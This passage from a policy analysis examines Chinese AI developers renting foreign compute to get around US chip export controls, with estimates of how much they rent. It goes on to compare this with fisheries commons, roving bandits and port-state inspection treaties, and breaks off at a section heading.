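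The companies typically leased data centers that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. Because US rules also applied to buyers whose ultimate parent was Chinese, a Chinese company could not simply buy the chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but a Singaporean company could buy them and legally rent out their use.

These arrangements can involve several companies. In one, according to ServerNews, a US-registered company with ties to the Chinese server maker Inspur helps procure Nvidia hardware for Aolani, a data center operator. Aolani then rents the computing power to ByteDance, which uses the chips without owning them.

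Other deals came to light one at a time, mostly through journalists. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, lists several. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train systems for finance and science. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, which suggests they did not regard renting there as a stopgap.

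Tan argues that the problem may be smaller than it looks, because 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. A rough calculation only partly supports this. If a Blackwell chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, and each H100-equivalent sustains 400 trillion operations a second (about 40% of its peak), INF Tech's chips would perform about 1.8×10^25 operations in 90 days, roughly one twenty-eighth of what Grok 4 used. That is well short of the frontier, but by one order of magnitude rather than several. Tencent's 15,000 chips, in a single cluster, would perform about 1.2×10^26 operations in the same period, almost a quarter of Grok 4's total.

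Most of the known sites are in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. Japan has attracted some of the business, and Chinese companies are also expanding their access to data centers in the Middle East. These companies could also have legally rented chips inside the United States. Tan thinks some probably did, but that most preferred other countries because the US government can more easily collect intelligence on computers within its own borders. If Tan is right, they chose sites partly based on who could watch them, which would also matter to a developer trying to avoid a safety rule.

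### What stayed in China

DeepSeek was the main exception in the *Financial Times* report. The company had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans took effect, and people familiar with its work said it trained its models in China. Huawei, which makes China's most powerful AI chips, had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's Hangzhou headquarters to help adapt those chips for training.

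Later reports suggest that DeepSeek may not have relied on its stockpile alone. In a November 2026 post on X, relayed by Business Standard, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cannot legally be sold to China. He did not say where the chips were, and they could have been rented abroad or smuggled into China. DeepSeek has also been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times. DeepSeek shows that a strong developer could stay in China, but a newer company would lack its stockpile.

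Domestic clusters were too small for everyone to follow its example. One of China's largest sites, Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. ByteDance plans to have more than five times as many megawatts in Johor, where it can rent Nvidia chips that do more work per watt. Companies also built several large clusters in China from smuggled hardware, but industry insiders told the *Wall Street Journal* that these fell far short of what training required.

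Chinese companies kept much of their inference at home too. They increasingly ran it on Chinese chips, because answering users' requests needs less powerful hardware than training. Dependence on foreign sites therefore varied by company. In Lin's Voice of America report, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, the consultant Paul Triolo named Moonshot and Alibaba as the developers that relied more heavily on those sites.

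Chinese law also kept some training in the country. Companies may not send private data abroad, so a developer customizing a model with a Chinese client's records has to do that work in China. The developer can still train the general model in Malaysia on public text, then bring the weights home and adapt them. The rule probably keeps only a small part of the computing in China, since fine-tuning needs so little.

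Some of the growth abroad had little to do with chips. CNA's *Ctrl-Alt-Pivot?* (August 2025) describes the expansion into Southeast Asia as a long-planned effort to win customers there. TikTok had promised to invest $8.8 billion in Thailand over five years, and Alibaba was opening data centers in Malaysia and the Philippines to sell cloud services. Companies would have built many of these sites under any export policy, because users want their provider nearby.

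US chip controls apply in Hong Kong as they do on the mainland, so a developer gains no better access to Nvidia chips by moving there. Yet in the summer of 2026, Chinese companies accounted for about 90% of recent data center leasing there, and rents had risen 90% since January. An analyst quoted by Bloomberg attributed the demand mainly to inference and the city's open internet. Chinese computing was spreading beyond the mainland even where it could not escape the controls, so not every Chinese lease in Johor should be counted as leakage.

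Companies have no reason, however, to train models near foreign customers, and the insiders who spoke to the *Financial Times* linked the increase directly to the H20 decision. But their account rests on timing, and they asked not to be named. Alibaba and ByteDance did not comment, and nobody has published a list of where each model was trained.

### How much compute they rented

Three groups have estimated, in H100-equivalents, how much foreign compute Chinese companies can use. Their headline figures differ less than they appear to.

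The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization in Washington, says in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that remote access could increase China's compute by at least 60% in 2026. The figure comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* by King (2026), who added up the deals that journalists and companies had reported and reached 670,000 H100-equivalents.

King also calculated a ceiling. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing, which left 16 million. She then subtracted the compute that American frontier developers use, which left 11 million, and sorting through the remaining smaller buyers reduced the total to about 9 million. This ceiling includes all the compute that anyone could rent, and King thinks actual Chinese use is much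 more likely to be near her minimum.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a central estimate of about 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks each uncertain number at random from a plausible range, adds the numbers up and repeats this many thousands of times. The inputs were ranges for known clusters, such as one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, and for sites in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. The simulation then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered deals. That multiplier is close to guesswork, and ChinaTalk calls the whole estimate "the mother of all uncertainties."

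The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, projects that remote access will provide about a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Business Standard reports from Nikkei Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the projected amounts as 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027. The totals also include chips made in China, legal imports and smuggled chips.

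A "boost of 60%" and "a quarter of the total" are different measures. Remote compute that adds 60% to what a country already has makes up 37.5% of the new total. The table converts all the estimates to both measures. King's base, and the shares and boosts that the groups did not publish, are calculated from the numbers above.

| Estimate | Rented abroad | All other Chinese compute | Share of total | Boost |
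|---|---|---|---|---|
| King, 2026 (minimum) | 0.67 million | about 1.1 million | 38% | 60% |
| ChinaTalk, 2026 | 1.03 million | 1.8 million | 36% | 57% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1.0 million | 3.6 million | 22% | 28% |
| Institute for Progress, 2027 | 2.8 million | 6.0 million | 32% | 47% |

Estimates of the compute China rents abroad in 2026 differ by a factor of about 1.5. Estimates of the compute inside China differ by a factor of more than three, which accounts for most of the disagreement over how much renting adds. A million rented H100-equivalents would add 28% to the Institute for Progress's estimate of compute inside China and at least 80% to King's.

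The similarity of King's and ChinaTalk's rental figures is only limited evidence that they are right, because both started from published reports of deals and may both have missed a large cluster if journalists did. In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also reached a total of about 2.8 million. That supports the overall total but doesn't confirm how much of it was abroad. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese customers, and none gave a figure.

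Even by King's minimum estimate, Chinese companies could use more American-designed compute by renting abroad than they had acquired through legal purchases. ChinaTalk estimates that all the foreign AI chips China ever bought legally amount to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. King's minimum would also be more than a fifth of the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China, although some of the rented chips may be in America, which would make that share smaller.

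ChinaTalk doubts that the rented chips are much use for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending signals over a distance. This seems mistaken, since distance does little harm to a training run, and one of its readers raised the same objection. The *Financial Times* report also describes companies using the rented chips for large training runs.

A better reason for caution is that these totals cover many sites. A million H100-equivalents spread across forty data centers cannot easily train one very large model, and some of them are used to answer customers' questions in Jakarta or Bangkok. The estimates measure how much computing Chinese companies could access. It is unknown how much of it they used for training, or how much that improved their models. Chinese developers had stayed about six months behind the American frontier, but the Institute for Progress attributes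 part of their ability to keep up to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Chinese companies could keep expanding abroad only while the legal gap stayed open. In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to some remote access, and bankers began to reconsider plans to finance more Nvidia chips for Aolani to rent to ByteDance.

### A foreign control, not a safety rule at home

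These Chinese companies all left because a foreign government had cut off their supply of chips and they could still use the chips elsewhere, not because they wanted to escape a safety rule. The case is therefore strong evidence about whether training can move, but weak evidence about whether a safety rule would make it move.

The condition for leaving in the previous section compares the cost of a rule with the cost of avoiding it. The Chinese case is evidence about the second cost. Companies found firms to rent them chips, moved their training and produced competitive models within months, despite the extra expense. If anything, this was harder for them than it would be for a developer fleeing a rule at home, because they could not own the chips, needed a non-Chinese firm as an intermediary, and depended on a loophole that the US government could close.

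The American controls, however, are an extreme case. A typical safety rule would require tests, reports or a delay, and a developer could comply and carry on. Chinese developers had no such option under the American controls. They could train on worse chips, find smuggled ones or go abroad. Their situation resembles the ban in the earlier example, where leaving was worth it at almost any price of computing, and it gives little reason to expect a reporting duty to have the same effect.

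The expected penalty was also close to zero. Renting was legal under American law, and Beijing had no wish to punish companies for training better models. A government that imposed its own training limit could more easily punish a developer that moved its training abroad, because the developer's managers, staff and bank accounts would usually still be within its jurisdiction.

China's ban on exporting private data comes closest to such a rule, since it is the only restriction here that the companies' own government imposed. Alibaba and ByteDance could have copied a client's records to Malaysia in hours, but according to the industry insiders, they did their training on such records in China.

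## Common-pool resources and roving exploitation

Economists and ecologists have long studied mobile users of shared resources. Their usual example is a fishing fleet that empties one ground and sails on to the next. If AI training works the same way, a country that tightens its rules alone may only shift the damage to other countries, and the remedies that saved some fisheries might work for AI too.

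### The open pasture

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) imagines a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds an animal keeps everything it sells for, but all the herders share the damage from the extra grazing. Suppose there are 20 herders, and each extra animal earns its owner $1 but does $3 of damage to the grass. The owner loses only $0.15 from that damage, so adding the animal pays. If all 20 herders add one, each gains $1 and loses $3.

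Hardin, an American ecologist, saw two main ways to prevent overuse. People could divide the resource into private property or keep it public and ration entry, for example by auction or lottery. Pollution was the same problem in reverse, because people put something harmful into a shared place instead of taking something useful out. A factory owner pays the whole cost of cleaning his waste but suffers only a share of the harm from dumping it. Nobody can fence off the air, so Hardin thought preventing pollution would take laws or taxes. He added that private property could encourage pollution, since the owner of a riverbank may feel entitled to dirty the water flowing past it. The only coercion he recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people it affects.

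### Users who govern themselves

Real herders usually talk to each other, unlike the herders in Hardin's example. The ecologist Fikret Berkes went to study Cree fishers in northern Canada in the 1970s, believing that governments had to protect resources from their users. He found an orderly and productive fishery with no government rules, as he recalls in *Commons Theory for Marine Resource Management in a Complex World* (Berkes 2005). The fishers changed areas when catches fell, and senior fishers informally controlled who fished where. Even medieval English villages, the setting usually given for Hardin's pasture, generally limited how many animals each owner could graze, and their commons lasted for centuries.

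Hardin's argument therefore applies to open-access resources, where anyone may take as much as they like, but not to every shared resource. In a later article for Econlib, he himself wrote of an "unmanaged commons".

Scholars now call something a common-pool resource if it is hard to keep people from using it and whatever one person takes is no longer there for others. Under this definition, the resource may belong to a private owner, a state, a community or nobody. Berkes reports successes and failures under each kind of ownership, but says scholars generally agree that open access cannot last.

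The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long sustained a shared resource, and in 1990 she published eight principles they tended to follow. In Berkes's summary, the communities set clear boundaries around the resource, fitted the rules to local conditions and let users help write them. They monitored use, matched the punishment to the offence and settled disputes cheaply. Higher authorities accepted their right to organize, and small local bodies sat within larger ones. Fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, had been fighting over the best spots. Within about a decade they worked out such a system, drawing lots for the spots and rotating among them.

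These arrangements depend on keeping outsiders away. Berkes argues that people limit their catch if they expect the future catch to be theirs, and lose their reason to do so if another group can come and take it. Ostrom chose to study small communities because self-government is easier to observe there. It is uncertain how far her principles extend to a resource that people all over the world can reach.

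### Bandits who settle down

Ostrom's communities stay in one place. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) compared people who stay with people who move on, though his subject was dictators. In his account, a roving bandit takes everything because he will soon be gone. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking only part of the harvest each year as a tax, because people will then plant again. He may also pay for roads and policing if they raise his income. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but also fought off roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits.

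How much a ruler cares about the country depends on his share of its income. If he collects a third, he will spend on public goods until the last dollar adds only three dollars to national income, because one of those three comes back to him. Similarly, a lobby that earns 1% of a country's income can gain from a policy that costs the country almost a hundred times what the lobby receives, because it bears only about 1% of the loss.

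A ruler who expects to lose power soon has reason to plunder even if he stays in one place. If he cares only about the next year, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would bring in that year. Olson says such a ruler has become a roving bandit.

Tyler Cowen doubted Olson's contrast between roving and stationary bandits in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006). He noted that Olson treats the stationary bandit much like a profit-maximizing business, and gave Stalin and Mao as real examples of stationary bandits. His objection applies well to dictators, who may want power or glory more than income, but less to fishing companies.

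### Sea urchins and sea cucumbers

In *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (2006), Berkes, Hughes and colleagues applied Olson's idea to the sea. They argued that fishing for a world market can empty a fishing ground before its managers react. One of their examples was the green sea urchin of Maine, whose roe is a delicacy in Japan.

*Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*, by Johnson, Wilson and colleagues, documents the growth and decline of Maine's urchin fishery. Divers and boats landed 1.4 million pounds of urchins in 1987, after two years with no recorded catch. The catch rose to about 42 million pounds in 1993, and by 1994 nearly 3,000 people had licenses. Harvesting began near Portland, where the first buyers were, and spread east along the coast as the western stocks declined. The catch fell to 25.8 million pounds in 1996 and 1.45 million in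 2009.

The state was slow to respond. It first required a special permit in 1992, stopped issuing new licenses in 1994 and gave the industry a formal advisory role in 1996, three years after the peak. It shortened the season and set size limits, but never capped the total catch. Johnson and colleagues think the main problem was scale. Urchins live on rocky ledges, and conditions can differ between ledges a few hundred meters apart. Maine controlled access separately for each half of the coast, but any license holder in a half could still strip any ledge there, so divers had little reason to leave urchins to breed.

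Maine also has a successful lobster fishery, where local groups of fishers defend their own territories. In the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries*, the marine scientist Bob Steneck, a co-author of the 2006 paper, credits local harvesters with learning to conserve lobsters for later generations. He also says that the urchin harvesters were from Maine, and that almost all of them had gone out of business. So in this case the buyers roved more than the boats did, because they could turn to another coast when Maine's urchins ran out.

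The worldwide figures make the story less tidy. Sonu (2003), in *The Japanese Sea Urchin Market*, gives landings by country, rounded here, in metric tons:

| Year | Japan | United States | Chile | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 27,500 | 37 | 3,800 | 32,600 |
| 1987 | 22,800 | 23,800 | 24,600 | 83,600 |
| 1995 | 13,700 | 27,200 | 54,600 | 117,000 |
| 2001 | 11,200 | 12,500 | 46,800 | 87,100 |

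Rising demand probably explains at least as much of the early spread of fishing as depletion does. Johnson and colleagues say the worldwide depletion began when Japan's stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, but Sonu's figures show no collapse then. Japan landed 26,900 tons in 1977, and the sharpest drop came in 1991. American and Chilean catches had grown enormously by 1987, while Japan's had fallen by only about a sixth since 1969.

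A falling catch does not prove overfishing either. Andrew, Agatsuma and colleagues note in *Status and management of world sea urchin fisheries* that a new fishery first removes animals that accumulated over many years, so its catch may later fall even if managers do nothing wrong. They still judge that the fisheries of Chile, Japan, Maine, California and Washington were probably overfished.

Sea cucumbers provide a broader test, because many countries fish them and most of the catch goes to Hong Kong. *Serial exploitation of global sea cucumber fisheries* (Anderson, Flemming and colleagues, 2011) used catch records from 1950 to 2006 to model how long a new fishery took to reach its peak. It estimated 34 years for a fishery that began in 1960 and six for one that began in 1990. New fisheries also opened farther and farther from Hong Kong. In a separate review of reports on 37 fisheries, the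 researchers found that overfishing had reduced the population in 81% of them and that 38% had no effective regulation.

The drop from 34 years to six is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the calculation leaves out fisheries that were still growing in 2006. Among the fisheries that began late, these would have been the slowest to peak. The calculation also rests on just 16 fisheries, and the records are poor. In 2006, countries reported importing 2.3 times as many sea cucumbers as they reported exporting. But depletion was not inevitable. Stocks in British Columbia recovered after managers tightened quotas and rotated the harvest between areas.

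Eriksson, Osterblom and colleagues (2015), in *Contagious exploitation of marine resources*, found that the number of countries supplying sea cucumbers to Hong Kong rose from 35 in 1996 to 83 in 2011. The share supplied by the ten largest exporters of 1996 fell from 92% to 43%, but the total hardly changed because newer suppliers made up the difference. Neither distance from Hong Kong nor the quality of a country's government explained which countries joined the trade. Buyers apparently went wherever there were sea cucumbers rather than seeking out weak governments.

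The movements of toothfish fleets in the Southern Ocean looked more like rule avoidance. Eriksson and colleagues describe how illegal boats moved to other waters as Britain, and later France and Australia, enforced their limits more strictly.

### A fisher with two sites

Moving makes conservation less attractive. Suppose a fisher can catch a fishing ground's entire stock now and earn 100, or leave the stock intact and earn 10 a year forever. At a discount rate of 8%, the yearly income is worth 10 ÷ 0.08 = 125 today, so an owner with only this site conserves it. At any rate above 10%, even a secure owner would do better to take everything at once.

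Now suppose the fisher can move to a second, identical site next year at a cost of 10. Nobody else can fish at the first site while the fisher is there, but anyone can take what is left afterward. Stripping both sites is worth 100 + (100 − 10) ÷ 1.08, or about 183, well above the 125 from staying. Staying is the better choice only if moving costs more than 73.

Secure rights change the result, even though the fisher can move as easily as before.

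| What the fisher does | Rights it needs | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and conserves one site | Control while present | 125 |
| Strips one site now and the other next year | None after leaving | 183 |
| Conserves the first site and strips the second next year | Secure right to the first | 208 |
| Conserves both, paying the 10 now | Secure rights to both | 240 |

A fisher with rights to only one of two sites looks after that one and strips the other. Depletion therefore spreads from place to place only when users are mobile and lack secure rights. Insecure rights can ruin a single site without any movement, as in Hardin's pasture. Mobility alone does no harm if users expect to return, as the Cree fishers did when they rotated between areas.

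SESMAD's *Roving banditry*, an entry in a research database on environmental management, adds that the pattern is more likely when the resource sells for a high price in a large market, trading is cheap, and users do not feel the effects of depleting any one place. Another SESMAD entry classifies a group of licensed Australian toothfish operators as not being roving bandits, because there is good evidence that they invested heavily in conserving the stock. They fished for the same kind of fish as the illegal boats that kept moving. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the licensed operators' rights, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

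### Which AI resources are common-pool

A resource that AI development uses is a common-pool resource if it is hard to keep people from using it and one person's use leaves less for everyone else.

| Resource | Hard to exclude users? | Use leaves less for others? | Common-pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and rented compute | No | Yes | No |
| Published algorithms | Yes | No | No |
| Grid capacity | No, but utilities may have to serve or may misprice it | Yes | Partly |
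| Water | Depends on the source | Yes | Partly |
| Safety from AI accidents and misuse | Yes | Yes, as each risky project adds danger | Yes, as a shared sink |

Chips are scarce, but their owners can turn customers away. If demand grows, the price rises, and the owner has good reason to maintain the machines. A chip shortage is an ordinary market shortage and doesn't lead to the kind of ruin Hardin described.

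The electricity grid is a closer fit because its capacity is limited, and a large data center can use up the spare power a town was counting on. But a grid operator can refuse to connect a new customer, as Ireland's did around Dublin, whereas Maine could not stop a licensed diver from visiting a particular ledge.

The resemblance to a commons is mostly in how utilities divide costs. Suppose a new data center uses 10% of a region's electricity and makes the utility spend $100 million on lines and power plants. If the utility divides that cost among its customers according to use, the data center pays $10 million and the other customers pay the remaining $90 million. The owner is then in much the same position as Hardin's herder. The utility can solve the problem by charging the owner for the whole expansion, if its regulator allows that.

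A new data center can also lower other people's electricity bills. Much of a grid's cost is the same however much power people use, so when the grid has spare capacity, another customer can help pay for existing equipment. If the grid has to expand to serve the data center, the cost of expansion may outweigh the saving.

*When Cryptomining Comes to Town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) estimates that cryptocurrency mining in upstate New York cost households and small businesses more than $200 million a year in higher electricity bills, and that the extra local taxes made up for only a small part of it. The study used changes in the price of Bitcoin, which have little to do with the local economy, to separate the miners' effect from other causes. AI data centers use power in a similar way, but they might not have the same effect, because many operators sign long contracts that can make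 them pay for new supply.

The miners who overloaded Kazakhstan's grid after China's ban, some of whom soon moved on, came closest to Olson's roving bandits. But an overloaded grid recovers when the extra users leave, unlike an urchin bed, which may stay depleted after its harvesters move on. The lasting damage to the grid's other customers is financial, because they may have to pay for power lines the utility built for a customer who has left.

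Access to water varies more. A utility can meter a data center's piped supply and cut it off, but groundwater can be open to all if every landowner may pump from the same aquifer. A data center that evaporates groundwater to cool its chips may then be overusing a shared resource, as Hardin's herders overgrazed their common pasture. Among the physical inputs to AI, groundwater is the most like a fishery, though this depends on local law and on the cooling system, and some systems use very little water.

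### Risk as a shared sink

AI development most resembles a commons problem in the risks it might impose on others, rather than in the resources it uses up. A developer that skips safety tests saves the whole cost of testing, but if its model then helps a criminal attack a hospital or causes a serious accident, most of the harm falls on other people. Hardin's factory owner is in a similar position when he releases untreated waste.

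Secure ownership does not help here. The fisher with rights to both sites conserves them because it would bear the loss from overfishing. Owning chips outright gives a company a reason to protect the chips, but no additional reason to protect strangers from what it trains on them. The features that make compute easy to control give governments a way to enforce a rule against risky training without giving developers a reason to want one.

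LaCroix and Mohseni (2022) develop the comparison in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* by treating adherence to ethical guidelines as a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each developer does better by ignoring the guidelines. They model it with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. Cooperation is more likely in their model when groups are small, developers give up little by cooperating, and they think the risk of failure is high. Olson also thought that small groups could cooperate voluntarily, because each member gets a noticeable share of the benefit. That is mildly encouraging for frontier AI, which only a few companies can afford to develop.

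The model simplifies the choice that developers face. Some safety work pays for itself, because customers avoid products that fail and an accident can ruin the company responsible. In those cases the developer bears much more of the harm than Hardin's herder does. In other cases the incentives may be worse than the herder's, because a herder who holds back loses the profit on one cow, while a developer that delays a model may lose its market to a competitor. The current number of companies also matters less if the cost of reaching a dangerous capability keeps falling, since more developers would then have to cooperate.

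### Who is the rover?

The analogy fails in its most obvious application, the movement of training from one country to another, because a training run does not use up the place that hosts it. When a developer leaves Malaysia, the chips and the building are still there, and another customer can rent them the next day. Developers leave for a better price, more chips or different rules.

The harm from a dangerous model may also fall anywhere. A model trained in Johor could be used against people in Toronto or Lagos, whereas overfishing hurts the coast where it happens, so people there at least have a reason to stop it. The country whose strict rule drove the training away would still be exposed to the model, and would have lost its chance to inspect the data center. There is no early warning like the falling catch on Maine's western coast. Developers could train models carelessly for years without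 an accident, and nobody would know how much risk they had taken.

Data centers are also expensive to abandon. A roving fisher can sail away with most of their equipment, but the owner of a data center can take little except the chips, which earn nothing while in transit. Owners can probably leave most easily when their chips are old enough to replace, because they can install the new ones somewhere else.

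Developers that rent are more mobile, but not all of them are rovers. The Chinese companies that reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for years ahead are long-term tenants. A developer that rents a cluster for three months and then leaves is more like a rover, but it still pays for what it uses. It behaves like a rover only toward burdens that it leaves to others, such as the expense of a badly priced grid connection or a risk to the public.

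Host governments cannot move, but Olson's theory suggests that some of them may act with the short horizon of a roving bandit. A politician who faces an election next year can announce a data center and its construction jobs now, and leave later governments to deal with the power bills. The theory also fits the opposite danger, in which a government exploits a data center by attracting it with a tax break and then raising the tax once the owner can no longer leave cheaply.

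Some governments are more farsighted. When Singapore and the Irish grid operator limited new data centers, they acted like settled rulers, giving up investment to preserve electricity that their own people would need later.

They had less reason to worry about harm elsewhere. Suppose a training run brings the host country $10 million in taxes and other income, and the country would suffer 1% of any harm the model did. By Olson's arithmetic, hosting the run is in the country's own interest until the expected harm to the world reaches $1 billion. Like the fisher with secure rights to only one of the two sites, a government in that position will look after its own grid but be careless with a risk it shares with everyone else.

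This changes which remedies from fisheries are worth copying. Berkes and colleagues recommended secure rights for local users and, in a passage reproduced in Biopolitical's *Marine resources and property rights* (2006), added that restraints must be in place before the resource is at risk. Such rights can protect a ledge or an aquifer, but nobody can own the world's exposure to AI accidents. They also called for institutions with broad authority and a global perspective, because local ones react too slowly. This advice applies better to AI, where a developer can rent chips abroad in far less time than Maine took to require a permit.

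## Port inspections in fisheries

Governments cannot watch every fishing boat on the open ocean, but nearly every commercial catch has to come ashore before anyone can sell it. The Port State Measures Agreement, a treaty in force since 2016, requires its members to check foreign boats in port and turn away those that have fished illegally. Its ten-year record is evidence on whether countries can enforce limits on a mobile industry at a place it has to pass through.

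The treaty targets illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing. This includes fishing without a license, hiding part of a catch, and fishing under the flag of a country that has not accepted the rules for an area.

### Why flag states fail

On the high seas, beyond any country's waters, the country where a vessel is registered (its flag state) is mainly responsible for it. The flag state is supposed to license the vessel, track it and punish its owner for breaking the rules. But the vessel may never visit that country, and its owner may live somewhere else. Registries also earn fees from the ships they attract, so strict policing can drive customers away.

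Flags of convenience are countries that let foreign shipowners register under their flag. Global Fishing Watch's *Scientific study fuses multiple data sources to advance global understanding* reports that fleets whose vessels often change flags are over five times more likely to consist of foreign-owned vessels. The Maritime Executive's *study sheds new light on how reflagging helps illegal fishing* reports that 3% of identified fishing boats changed flags in a decade, compared with 28% of support vessels, which bring fuel to the boats and carry away their catch.

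Even a conscientious flag state would struggle to stop illegal fishing. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* argues that illegal fishing persists largely because the gains far exceed the risk of penalties, since small enforcement budgets have to cover a huge area. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* finds that the operators of the Southern Ocean's illegal toothfish boats moved to other waters and kept switching to the flags of countries with weaker governments. When the authorities did seize a vessel, its owner could sometimes get it back by paying a bond.

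Fishing vessels come into port, so a port state can inspect them without having to find them at sea. It also has full authority in its own harbor and can refuse a boat even if the flag state objects. A boat can stay at sea longer by transferring its catch to a refrigerated carrier ship, but the carrier then has to land the fish, and the treaty covers carriers too.

### The steps at the port

Countries adopted the *Agreement on Port State Measures* in 2009 through the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and it came into force on 5 June 2016. Its preamble leaves primary responsibility with flag states and treats port controls as an addition. The main duties apply only to vessels that fly another country's flag.

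Each member designates the ports that foreign fishing vessels may use, and it should have enough inspectors there. Anyone who wants to land tuna from a foreign vessel at one of these ports must ask before the vessel arrives and report its identity, flag, fishing licenses and the fish on board. Officials can then compare this information with license records, satellite tracks and lists of known offenders.

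Articles 7 to 10 of the *2009 Agreement on Port State Measures* (NUS Centre for International Law, 2009) cover these steps and the decision that follows. If officials have sufficient proof that the boat has fished illegally, they must refuse it entry or let it in only for inspection. A boat in distress may still enter for safety.

Even after a boat has entered port, the port state must stop it from landing or processing its catch if it has no valid license or if there is clear evidence that it caught its fish illegally in another country's waters. The port state must also refuse the boat fuel, supplies and repairs, except those needed for the crew's safety.

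Inspectors compare the fish in the hold with the boat's papers and check its nets or lines. The treaty requires members to inspect enough boats to achieve its aim, but it sets no fixed percentage. Members must start with boats that other ports have turned away.

The inspectors then send their results to the flag state and, where relevant, to other countries and the regional bodies that manage shared fisheries. Otherwise, a boat could try the next port with the same papers. In practice, this sharing is one of the weaker parts of the system. FAO's exchange for inspection records began operating only in 2023, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves, Reducing Opportunities for Illegally Caught Fish* (2026) finds that members have not yet made full use of the exchange's confidential reporting. FAO's global register of fishing vessels is also incomplete.

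Article 20 requires a member to investigate when another country reports evidence against one of the member's vessels. The member's controls on its own boats must also be at least as effective as its controls on foreign boats, but the treaty does not require them to be the same, and this has left a large gap.

### Who has joined

The treaty began with 25 parties and had 84 by September 2025. Equatorial Guinea became the 85th that October (FAO, *Equatorial Guinea becomes Party to the PSMA*, 2025). Moldova, which has no sea coast, followed in May 2026 (fundsforNGOs, 2026), bringing the total to 86, according to its Ministry of Agriculture and Food Industry. The European Union counts as one party, so the treaty covers about 110 countries, including almost three-quarters of those with a coast.

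China joined the Agreement on Port State Measures in April 2025. It took about 15% of the world's marine catch in 2023, according to FAO figures cited in Eco-Business' *Boost for the global fight against illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing*. In its first year as a member, China designated 23 ports and began inspecting foreign fishing vessels, the state news agency Xinhua reports. It also changed its fisheries law to require advance notice from foreign boats, according to *Event marking 10th anniversary of Agreement on Port State Measures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

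The world's ten busiest fishing ports are all in China, but Chinese ships made more than 99% of the visits to them in 2023. The treaty's main duties concern foreign ships, so they apply to very few of those visits. China's membership will matter more if Article 20 leads China to inspect its own boats more strictly.

A country can join the treaty before it is ready to apply it. The Comoros was already a member in October 2025, but its officials were still assessing which ports to designate in November 2026, according to FAO's *Accord relatif aux mesures du ressort de l’État du Port (AMREP)*.

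### Where vessels land their catch

Elizabeth Selig of Stanford University and her colleagues studied how vessels behaved in the five years before and after the treaty took effect. Stanford's *More scrutiny of domestic fleets could help deter illegal fishing* (2025) describes the study, published in *Science Advances*. The researchers used satellite tracks of vessels larger than 300 gross tons, which make up most of the fishing fleet on the high seas. The tracks don't show how much fish a vessel holds, so the researchers estimated each catch from the hours the vessel spent fishing and the engine power it used.

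| What they measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of the estimated catch landed in member countries | Doubled from 2016 to 2021 |
| Average distance to land a catch in a non-member country | Nearly doubled from 2016 to 2021 |
| Share of the estimated catch landed at domestic ports | From 31% in 2016 to 46% in 2021 |
| Share of port visits made by domestic vessels | From 45% in 2015 to 66% in 2021 |
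| Visits to member countries by vessels that had changed flag | 30% higher than in 2010–2015 |

The first two changes could have happened without any boat changing where it lands its catch. Suppose that ten ports, each in a different country, each receive 10% of the catch, and three of those countries are members. If three more join, the members' share rises from 30% to 60%. That would be progress, because more of the catch would pass through ports with a duty to check it, but it would not show that anyone had stopped fishing illegally.

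The move toward domestic ports is more worrying, because vessels landing in their own flag state avoid the treaty's main checks. Selig and her colleagues identify three ways a foreign operator could exploit this. A vessel can switch to the flag of the country where it plans to land. Boats that transfer fish at sea can all fly the flag of the country where the catch is landed. Some members also treat vessels from their overseas territories as domestic.

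The figures do not show how often operators do this on purpose. Changing flags is legal, and a company may do it to gain fishing rights. Recorded visits could have risen because more vessels carried trackers. The pandemic may also explain some of the move toward domestic ports, since 2021 fell within it and several Pacific countries had restricted foreign vessels. Majuro, a tuna port in the Marshall Islands, lost an estimated 60 to 70% of its fishing traffic in 2020.

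### Did risky boats go elsewhere?

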